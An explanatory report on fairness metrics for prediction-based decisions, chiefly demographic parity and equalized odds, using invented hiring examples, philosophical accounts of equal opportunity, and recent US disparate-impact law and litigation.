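# Demographic parity, equalized odds and the limits of fairness metrics as measures of equal opportunity

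## Predictions, groups and two ideas of equal opportunity

Demographic parity and equalized odds are statistical tests of fairness for decisions based on predictions, such as whether to grant a loan, hire an applicant or release a defendant before trial. Both compare decisions across social groups, such as men and women. A decision rule satisfies demographic parity when the same share of each group receives the favourable decision. It satisfies equalized odds when its error rates are the same in each group. Research on such tests grew quickly after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that helps officials in many US states predict who will reoffend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*.

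Equal opportunity is an older and wider idea. It concerns people's chances of getting an education, a good job or a decent income, and what those chances depend on. If an employer's hiring software passes a fairness test, the result is evidence about how the employer handed out one set of jobs on one occasion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the standard tests measure how favourable decisions are distributed, not the consequences of those decisions. The tests also leave out what happened before the decisions, including how the applicants became qualified.

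### From a prediction to a decision

An employer wants to predict which applicants would do a job well. The employer has facts about each applicant, called features, such as test results and years of experience. The outcome to predict is called the target, Y, where Y = 1 if the applicant would do the job well and Y = 0 if not. A learning algorithm estimates how the features relate to the target from records of past employees' features and performance. It can then turn a new applicant's features into a score. Ideally, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of people with those features would do the job well. The employer picks a threshold and selects everyone who scores above it.

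The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the standard result that if hiring a poor worker is exactly as bad as turning away a good one, the best rule selects everyone with a score above one half. An employer who fears bad hires more will set a higher threshold, and so will turn away more people who would have done well.

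The employer chooses the target, and the mathematics does not require a good choice. *Relative notions of fairness*, the next chapter of the same book, describes a hypothetical firm that looks for applicants likely to accept a particularly low salary. Such a firm could treat like cases alike by its own standard, but few people would consider willingness to accept low pay a form of merit. The mathematics also assumes that Y is fixed before any decision is made, which is often false. For example, a college that predicts a student will drop out may provide extra teaching, and the student may stay.

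The tests also need to know each person's group, usually defined by race, sex or a similar category that has been a basis for systematic mistreatment in the past. Deleting the category from the features is a poor safeguard, because other features carry the same information. A visit to pinterest.com, an example from *Classification*, is only a faint clue to a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains enough such clues for a good guess. Demographic parity and equalized odds therefore compare the decisions themselves across groups.

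### Two groups of applicants

In an invented example, an employer receives applications for the same kind of job from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Of these applicants, 600 in group A and 300 in group B would do the job well. The example leaves the cause of this gap open for now. Schooling, past discrimination, differences in who applied and a flawed measure of good work could each produce it. No real employer would have these numbers, since employers do not find out how the people they turned away would have performed.

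Suppose the employer applies one threshold to everybody and selects 560 people from group A and 250 from group B. Among those selected from group A, 480 would do the job well and 80 would not. Among those selected from group B, 180 would and 70 would not.

| Term | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (Y) | Whether the applicant would do the job well | Yes for 600, no for 400 | Yes for 300, no for 700 |
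| Base rate | Share of the group for whom the target is true | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the employer selects | 560 of 1,000 = 56% | 250 of 1,000 = 25% |
| True positive rate | Among people for whom the target is true, the share whom the employer selects | 480 of 600 = 80% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Among people for whom the target is false, the share whom the employer selects | 80 of 400 = 20% | 70 of 700 = 10% |

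The last two definitions follow Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced equalized odds. Write Ŷ = 1 when the employer selects an applicant. The true positive rate is then Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability of selection given that the applicant would do the job well, and the false positive rate is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Both are computed within a single group. Together with the base rate they fix the selection rate:

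selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for group A and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25 for group B. A gap in selection rates can therefore come from different base rates, different treatment of people with the same Y, or both, as it does here.

The false positive rate is easy to miscalculate by dividing by the wrong number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness divides the false positives by the number of people the algorithm predicts to have the trait, which gives the false discovery rate instead. In the example, this error would reverse the comparison. The correct false positive rate is higher for group A, at 20% against 10% for group B, but dividing by the number selected gives 14% for group A (80 of 560) and 28% for group B (70 of 250).

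The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the hiring example, it means selection for something people want. Analysts who predict crime or loan default often use it for the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone the system wrongly flags as a risk.

The whole table can be filled in from four counts per group: good workers selected, good workers rejected, poor workers selected and poor workers rejected. Neither test uses any other information about these 2,000 people beyond those eight numbers. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because the result does not depend on what the features are or how the rule uses them. They see this as a practical advantage, since the inner workings of a scoring system are often secret and an outsider who knows only scores, groups and outcomes can still run the test.

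The drawback is that these rates leave out people who decide not to apply, as a loan example in *Relative notions of fairness* shows. The same problem can arise with jobs. Suppose a random half of group B decides not to apply, perhaps because the employer has discouraged them. Group B now has 500 applicants, of whom 150 would do the job well. The employer selects 90 of those 150 and 35 of the other 350. Every percentage in the table stays the same, so the employer still passes any test of these rates that it passed before, but half as many people from group B get a job. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that statistical criteria alone are not enough to certify a system as fair, but they also reject the view that the criteria have no moral content.

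### A fair contest and fair life chances

Philosophers disagree about what equal opportunity requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Equality of Opportunity* arranges their answers from formal to substantive. The thinnest formal view requires only that no law or threat keep anyone from competing. Thicker versions also rule out nepotism and discrimination by race or sex, and a meritocratic version adds that the best qualified candidate should win. From here on, "formal equality of opportunity" means that positions are open to all and awarded on relevant qualifications alone. It is mainly a rule for choosing among candidates. On substantive views, it also matters whether people had the means to become good candidates.

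In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) describe the contrast as one between fair contests and fair life chances. A contest is fair if it is open to everyone and judges competitors only on relevant merits. Life chances are fair if people's lifetime prospects do not depend on circumstances such as race, sex or their parents' wealth. They argue that research on fair algorithms has worked with the idea of a fair contest and almost entirely overlooked fair life chances.

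The best-known illustration of the difference is in the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality", reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Williams imagines a society that attaches great prestige to its warrior class, whose duties require physical strength. Warriors used to come only from certain wealthy families. Reformers then open recruitment to everyone through a suitable competition, but the wealthy families still supply virtually all the warriors because the rest of the population is too poorly fed to be strong. When the reformers complain, the wealthy reply that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

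Williams thought most people would find this answer feeble, even cynical, and he called the supposed equality of opportunity "quite empty". Suppose equal opportunity means only that nobody is denied a good on grounds inappropriate to it. Then people who sincerely believed wealth was an appropriate ground for schooling could allocate school places by wealth and call the result equal opportunity, which is absurd. Williams therefore adds a second requirement, that people from all sections of society have an equal chance of satisfying the grounds for receiving the good.

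On Williams's account, a system falls short if the good goes disproportionately to some sections of society and the others suffer from a disadvantage that further reform could remove, so not every unequal result counts against it. Both conditions clearly hold in the warrior society, because poverty causes the hunger, hunger causes the weakness, and the society could distribute its wealth differently. Real cases are harder to judge because the causes are less visible. Williams's example was the "eleven-plus", the examination that decided which English children went to grammar school. Children from professional homes did better on it than working-class children. He argued that giving two children the same paper at eleven applies the same criteria to one child "as affected by favourable conditions" and another as affected by unfavourable but curable ones.

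Later writers changed the story slightly, and their version is closer to modern hiring. In the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's retelling in *What is equal opportunity?* (2014), warriors and non-warriors are hereditary castes, and the reform is a fair athletic contest for sixteen-year-olds. The warriors' children win because they are better fed and more confident, and have in effect been training for the contest all their lives. They win even if the judges are unbiased, and they really are better qualified. Any unfairness arose in the sixteen years before the contest.

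Defenders of the fair contest can reasonably object that the demand for fair life chances has no obvious stopping point. If the poor are given enough food, the rich may still send their children to schools that teach swordsmanship. If every school teaches it, rich parents can pay for private lessons. Fishkin grants that a state could not cancel out everything parents do for their children, and that trying would be dystopian. He still finds a fair contest alone unsatisfying, because it leaves everyone in the warrior society where family background would have put them. Fair life chances are therefore a matter of degree, and it may still be reasonable to want more than a fair contest.

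Much of the disagreement is about when the competition starts, as the economist John Roemer, cited in *Relative notions of fairness*, described it. The warriors' children won fairly if it starts on the day of the test, but they had a sixteen-year lead if it starts at birth. Some people take positions in between and think selectors should make some allowance for an unequal start. Texas, for example, guarantees a place at its state-funded universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class, wherever the school is, so that a student at a badly funded school competes with classmates who had much the same teaching.

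### A metric with the same name

One of the statistical tests is called "equal opportunity", so it is easily confused with the ideal. Hardt and colleagues gave that name to a weaker version of equalized odds, which constrains only the true positive rate instead of two rates. In their example, people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group, but the test places no condition on people who would default. The name is still in use and still associated with the ideal. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces the ideal of egalitarian philosophers such as John Rawls and then describes the gap in true positive rates as a translation of it. This report calls the test the equal-opportunity metric to distinguish it from the ideal.

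The employer in the example fails this test because its true positive rates are 80% and 60%. The warrior society can pass. If 500 of every 1,000 warriors' children and 10 of every 1,000 other children are strong enough to serve, and the contest selects exactly those children, the true positive rate is 100% in both castes. The false positive rate is zero in both, so the contest also satisfies equalized odds. Neither rate reflects the hunger or the missing years of training, because both are calculated from the children's strength at sixteen, regardless of its causes. The selection rates do differ, at 50% for the warriors' children and 1% for everyone else.

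## Demographic parity: equal selection rates

Demographic parity directly measures the gap in selection rates between the warriors' children and everyone else, without using any information about who was strong enough to serve. Leaving out that information makes the metric easy to check, but critics object to the omission.

### Independence of decision and group

Write G for a person's group. A decision rule satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, when the decision Ŷ is statistically independent of G. For groups A and B this means:

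Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

An applicant's group then gives no information about whether the employer selected that applicant. A stricter version requires the distribution of scores to be the same in each group, so that selection rates are equal at any threshold the employer picks.

Exact equality is rare, so analysts measure how far a rule falls short. They either subtract one selection rate from the other or divide the lower by the higher. The employer in the running example selects 56% of group A and 25% of group B, which gives a difference of 31 percentage points and a ratio of 0.45. The two measures can disagree about which of two firms is closer to parity. A firm that hires 2% of one group and 1% of the other has a difference of one point and a ratio of 0.5, while a firm that hires 60% and 50% has a difference of ten points and a ratio of 0.83. The ratio also depends on whether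 the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the bank rejects the second group twice as often.

Computer scientists took up the idea because they worried about algorithms learning from biased records. In *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) looked for the most accurate model whose predictions do not depend on group. One of their methods weights each past record by the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by that combination's actual frequency. If the 2,000 people in the running example were past records, each good worker from group B would get a weight of 1.5 and each good worker from group A a weight of 0.75. Both groups would then count as having 450 good workers. An algorithm that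 learns from the weighted records finds no link between group and outcome, which moves its predictions towards parity but does not guarantee it.

*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) borrowed the ratio form and its 0.8 cut-off from American employment law. It proposed "repairing" the features. Each person keeps the same rank within their own group, but the procedure shifts the groups' scores until the distributions match, so nobody can work out a person's group from the scores. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) defined statistical parity largely to show that it was inadequate by itself.

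### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor can check demographic parity with a list of decisions and each person's group, without a record of who was qualified, which employers never have in full. If supervisors routinely underrate workers from group B, every rate that depends on Y will be wrong, but the selection rates will still be right.

Group labels can be hard to obtain. When analysts of lending have no data on race, they often estimate it from borrowers' surnames and addresses. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* criticizes this practice, citing critics who point to high error rates for racial minorities. An auditor who puts people in the wrong groups will get the wrong selection rates, even if the list of decisions is accurate.

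Since 1966, U.S. companies with at least 100 employees have filed a yearly count of their workers by race and sex with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. In July 2026, the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and might encourage discrimination. The reports count people who already have jobs, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them alone, but they help outsiders decide which employers to examine more closely.

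### The perfect predictor fails

Suppose the employer in the example has 900 places and a perfect predictor, though no real predictor is perfect. It selects everyone who would do the job well, 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, and nobody else. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the employer fails demographic parity.

To satisfy demographic parity while filling all 900 places, the employer must take 450 people from each group. It then turns away at least 150 good workers from group A. Group B has only 300 good workers, so at least 150 of the people selected from it would do the job badly. Changing the number of places does not reduce the total number of mistakes. Hiring 300 people from each group means turning away at least 300 good workers from group A, and hiring 600 from each means taking at least 300 poor workers from group B. At any common selection rate between 30% and 60%,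 the employer makes at least 300 mistakes, which is the gap between the base rates multiplied by the 1,000 people in each group.

Hardt and colleagues made this objection when they proposed equalized odds, because demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender loses profit under parity for the same reason. How much the objection matters depends on what produced the base rates. If the 30% for group B comes from a faulty measure of good work, a predictor that matches it perfectly only reproduces the fault. Some defenders of parity go further and say that a rule should not pass on a gap that injustice created, even when the measure is accurate. But if the measure is accurate, parity denies jobs to 150 people in group A who would have done them well and may have had no part in causing the gap.

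### Careful in one group, careless in the other

The employer could also satisfy parity in a way that few people would call fair. It could study group A's applications closely and pick 450 good workers, then fill the other 450 places by drawing names from group B at random. The selection rates would be equal, even though only about 30% of those drawn from group B, or 135 people, would do the job well.

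| How the employer fills 900 places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Good workers selected | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 600 | 300 | 900 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, careful in both groups | 450 | 450 | 750 | 75% | 100% |
| Parity, random choice in group B | 450 | 450 | 585 | 75% | 45% |

A good worker from group B now has a 45% chance of a job, against 75% for a good worker from group A. Every recruit from group A then does well, while 315 of the 450 from group B do badly, and a manager who looks only at these results may conclude that people from group B make poor employees. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this with the "glass cliff", in which firms appoint women or people of colour as chief executives when the business is in trouble, and replace them when it does badly.

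An employer could select equal shares of two groups but deliberately choose badly from one of them. Dwork and colleagues described a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which a selector chooses unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. They also pointed out that an advertiser could show an offer to equal shares of two groups but, within one group, pick the people least likely to want it. Hardt and colleagues noted that poor selection from one group can also arise unintentionally, when an employer has plenty of past data on one group and very little on the other, so that its predictions are good for the first and close to guesswork for the second.

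Parity's defenders can answer part of this objection. An employer who wants good workers has every reason to pick the best 450 from each group, and parity allows this. The objection is therefore weaker when parity is used to constrain an employer who is trying to choose well than when it is used to certify that a selection is fair. It still applies in full when the employer wants to choose well but lacks the data to do so, for example because its test works only on group A.

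### The four-fifths rule

The closest legal counterpart to demographic parity is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer in the running example has a ratio of 0.45, well below the 0.8 threshold, and even the perfect predictor reaches only 0.5. With 900 places, the employer would have to take 400 people from group B and 500 from group A to reach 0.8.

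The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. Agencies may disregard a low ratio when the numbers are too small to be meaningful. They may also find adverse impact above 80% if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged members of one group from applying. That last exception covers qualified people who never apply, whom selection rates leave out. Makers and regulators of hiring software have since adopted the same ratio, including pymetrics and New York City in its Local Law 144.

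Failing the ratio test does not by itself break the law. The guidelines belong to disparate-impact law, under which a neutral-looking policy can be illegal if it causes disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, whatever the employer intended. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) contrasts this with disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs disparate-impact claims in employment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, describes a three-step procedure for these claims. First, the person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by demonstrating that it is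 "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The law differs from demographic parity because it allows a job-relatedness defence. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the 1971 case that established the doctrine, a power company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court ruled against the company. An employer whose perfect predictor also excluded black workers disproportionately would have an excellent defence, since no selection method could be more closely related to the job.

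Equal final selection rates do not protect an employer from liability, either. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test first. About 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 22.9% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that these final rates were a defense. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because a black candidate who failed an irrelevant test had still lost a chance at promotion, even if other black candidates were promoted.

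Employers also face legal limits on how they raise a low ratio. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans them from using different cut-off scores, or adjusting test scores, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so they cannot simply set a lower threshold for group B. An American employer who applied Feldman and colleagues' repair to job test scores would probably break that ban. Discarding test results can also be illegal. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the department had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

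### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order (Federal Register, 2025) opens with the principle that all citizens are treated equally under the law, which it describes as guaranteeing "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". Trump told every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). He also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs.

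The Office of Legal Counsel extended this argument on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. It reasoned that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers will make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that the government may not pressure them to do this. Its main example was Ricci. On its reading, disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect practices that probably hide intentional discrimination.

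This would make the employer's defence much easier. The guidelines expect an employer whose process has an adverse impact to validate it, usually with a study showing that the test predicts or represents performance on the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential documentation requirements for one type of study. The Office would instead presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. A person suing would also have to prove that the practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work as well and cost no more. The employer in the running example would no longer need a study to justify its ratio of 0.45, and an applicant would have to show that the selection method was arbitrary.

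Griggs fits this reading poorly. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court said that good intent does not save a procedure that works as a "built-in headwind" against a group. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the risk of intentional discrimination was still serious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history may explain why the company deserved to lose, but the Court did not base its decision on a finding of intent.

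The opinion does not amend Title VII. Zheliabovskii (2026) explained in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims and that Supreme Court precedent still binds the courts. But the federal government has become less willing to bring such claims itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that had used the theory against car dealers, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. A footnote to its statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" for assessing statistical disparities. The agency will continue to bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending.

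The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may be withdrawn next. The EEOC put their withdrawal on its regulatory agenda. In July, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described the agenda as a statement of intent with no legal effect of its own. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the agency had sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. Accounts differ on how many steps remain. The law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists the planned withdrawal as a final rule, whereas Law360 calls it a proposal.

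Withdrawal would remove the official source of the 80% figure but not the three-step procedure, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Courts could still accept a ratio of selection rates as evidence. Disparate-impact claims also remain available in housing, where the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015, and under some state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the federal retreat does not override those state laws.

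### Irrelevant barriers and unequal results

Both sides of this dispute claim to defend equal opportunity. The Trump administration holds that an employer gives people equal opportunity by treating them as individuals and ignoring their race and sex. In its view, unequal results prove little because they can have many innocent causes outside the employer's control. It fears that a law based on group totals will push employers into using quotas, and that some applicants will then lose jobs because of their race.

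Supporters of disparate impact law focus on the barriers that applicants face. The Court in Griggs wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", and it compared them to the milk in Aesop's fable, offered to the fox and the stork in a vessel that only one of them can drink from. A requirement can be identical for everyone and still shut out one group for no good reason. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, from the advocacy group Free Press, defends disparate impact as a key tool against policies that are neutral on their face but discriminatory in effect. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the president misunderstood the law, and objects that he pushed agencies both to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift existing remedies.

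The two positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests, because an intelligence test unrelated to the job also violates formal equality of opportunity. Much of the practical disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, an employer with very unequal selection rates must show that its test is relevant. The Office of Legal Counsel would assume relevance and leave the applicant to disprove it. An applicant rarely has the personnel records needed to do that, and a small employer may be unable to afford a validation study, so who has the burden of proof will often decide the case.

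Neither position would help the poor families in Williams's warrior society much. With a ratio of 0.02, the contest would fail the four-fifths rule, but the army would point out that soldiers need strength. The contest would then remain lawful even under the stricter version of disparate-impact law, unless someone found an equally effective test with less disparate impact.

### A parity test before the Supreme Court

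In a case now before the Supreme Court, the people alleging discrimination are attacking a test based on selection rates, which reverses the usual roles. A parents' group says the school district in Montgomery County, Maryland, changed the admissions rules for four selective middle schools to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. The group is suing under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause instead of Title VII, so it must prove intent.

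The district used to admit pupils on grades, a test of cognitive abilities and teachers' recommendations. After consultants reported racial and economic disparities in admissions, it began to compare pupils with others from similar schools. It later introduced a lottery for pupils who scored at or above the 85th percentile among pupils from similar schools. According to the parents' data in the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a child at one of the schools with the least poverty needed a score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the lottery for the science program, while a child at one of the poorest schools needed only the 60th. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents the new policy as a response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

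A federal trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the school district had intended to discriminate. Under the appeals court's rule, a group must show that its share of admitted pupils is lower than its share of applicants. This is equivalent to showing that its selection rate is below the overall rate. If a group supplies 40% of applicants and receives 40% of places, the two rates are equal, and if it receives more than 40%, its rate is higher. The appeals court had adopted the rule in an earlier case from Fairfax County, Virginia, where Asian Americans made up slightly less than half of applicants. They received 54.36% of offers under a new policy, according to JD Supra, down from between 65% and 75%. The challenge failed because their share of offers still exceeded their share of applicants.

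The parents reply that the Constitution protects individuals, not groups, so a child rejected because of race has a complaint even if enough other children of the same race got in. Connecticut's black candidates won with similar reasoning in 1982. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the appeals court's approach would allow deliberate discrimination against Asians and other minorities. He discloses that his wife represented the plaintiffs in the Fairfax case. His point about the rule is sound to the extent that equal selection rates cannot show why a school chose its pupils. Whether Montgomery County acted from a racial motive is a separate question. Comparing children with others at similar schools can also allow for unequal starts, much like Texas's guarantee to the top tenth of every high school class.

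The justices agreed on 19 October 2026 to decide whether such a plaintiff must show a disparate impact relative to the group's share of the applicant pool. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December and the school board's on 19 January 2027, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law. If the parents win, proportional admissions will no longer block a claim of intentional discrimination, though the parents will still have to prove intent. If they lose, any school district in the country could set out to reduce one group's numbers and be safe from such a claim, as long as the group's share of places did not fall below its share of applicants.

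## Equalized odds: equal error rates

Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, whether or not they are qualified. Equalized odds compares qualified people in one group with qualified people in the other, and does the same for unqualified people. A perfect predictor passes this test even when base rates differ. But an auditor needs to know who was qualified, which a list of decisions does not show.

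### Independence once the target is known

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as the independence of the decision Ŷ and the group G given the target Y. Under equalized odds, if someone already knows whether an applicant would do the job well, learning the applicant's group would not help them guess whether the employer selected the applicant. Selection can still be correlated with group, but only because the target is.

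When the target is yes or no, the condition must hold for each of its two values, which gives two equations:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the second makes the false positive rates equal. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists *separation* and *error rate balance* as other names for this condition. Useless rules can also satisfy it. An employer who hires everybody, or tosses the same coin for every applicant, has equal error rates in all groups.

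The equal-opportunity metric keeps only the first equation, so a lender can satisfy it while approving future defaulters from one group more often than those from another. The metric's name causes confusion when Y = 1 stands for a bad outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the metric as equal *false* positive rates because Y = 1 in that paper means a default or a crime.

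Suppose the employer in the running example has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It then selects these numbers of people:

Group A: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 480 + 80 = 560

Group B: 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 700 = 240 + 140 = 380

The selection rates are 56% and 38%, a ratio of 0.68, so this employer would fail the four-fifths rule. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the gap in base rates, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A rule can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or selection is unrelated to the target. The employer would also fail predictive parity, since 86% of its recruits from group A would do well but only 63% of those from group B.

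Equalized odds allows very unequal results. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives an example in which an employer satisfies the metric while making eight of nine job offers to men. People disagree about whether this counts against the metric, because the answer depends on why fewer women in the example are qualified and whether the employer should do anything about that disparity.

### The correction procedure

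Hardt and colleagues also showed how to adjust an existing score so that decisions based on it satisfy equalized odds. Their method, a form of post-processing, changes how scores are turned into decisions without changing the trained model. The analyst needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set it up, but each later decision requires only the person's score and group.

Suppose the employer's score in the running example sorts applicants into bands and separates good workers from poor ones less well in group B.

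| Group | Score band | Good workers | Poor workers | Share who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 390 | 40 | 91% |
| A | High | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| A | Middle | 90 | 120 | 43% |
| A | Low | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| B | High | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| B | Middle | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| B | Low | 60 | 490 | 11% |

The employer considers turning away a good worker 1.25 times as bad as hiring a poor one, so its best single threshold is a 44% chance of doing well. At that threshold, it hires the top and high bands, which are the original 560 people from group A and 250 from group B. The true positive rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

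An analyst can plot each group's error rates on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each possible threshold gives one point per group. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, because the employer hires more good workers and more poor ones. Each group's points form a curve, called an ROC curve, from 0% on both axes (hire nobody) to 100% on both (hire everybody). Group A's true positive rate is 65% at a false positive rate of 10%, 80% at 20%, and 95% at 50%. Group B's is 60% at a false positive rate of 10% and 80% at 30%.

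The employer can also toss a coin for each applicant to decide which of two thresholds to apply. Its error rates will then be an average of the rates at those thresholds, so it can reach any point on the straight line between them. Coin tosses therefore let the employer reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, which represents random guessing. Equalized odds requires the same point for all groups, so that point must be in the overlap of their regions. Group B's curve is lower than group A's everywhere except at its ends, so the overlap is group B's region. The rates of 80% and 20% worked out above are outside it, because the employer cannot use this score to find 80% of group B's good workers without also letting through 30% of its poor ones.

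Among the points in the overlap, the analyst picks the one with the smallest total loss from mistakes. There are 900 good workers and 1,100 poor ones. If rejecting a good worker counts as a loss of 1.25 units and hiring a poor one counts as 1, a true positive rate of 80% with a false positive rate of 30% means rejecting 180 good workers and hiring 330 poor ones, for a total loss of 1.25 × 180 + 330 = 555 units. The main alternative, 60% with 10%, gives a loss of 560.

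In group B, the employer lowers its threshold to include the middle band, which gives exactly the rates it needs. No single threshold gives those rates in group A. One solution is to hire everyone in the top band and nobody in the low band, and to toss a coin for each of the 340 people in the high and middle bands. On average this selects 480 good workers and 120 poor ones, so the rates are again 80% and 30%.

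The equal-opportunity metric is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. The employer can keep its old threshold for group A and lower the one for group B, without deciding any applications by coin toss.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 560 | 250 | 80% and 60% | 20% and 10% | 450 |
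| Equal-opportunity metric | 560 | 450 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 515 |
| Equalized odds | 600 | 450 | 80% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 555 |

Researchers still use the procedure. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalizing error rates. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies group thresholds, with random mixtures where necessary, to models that predict which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction.

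Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible estimate of the target from all the features, no other rule that satisfies equalized odds beats the corrected one. If the score is close to the best, the corrected rule is too. Woodworth (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that in other cases the corrected rule can be much worse than necessary, and concluded that the model should account for equalized odds during training.

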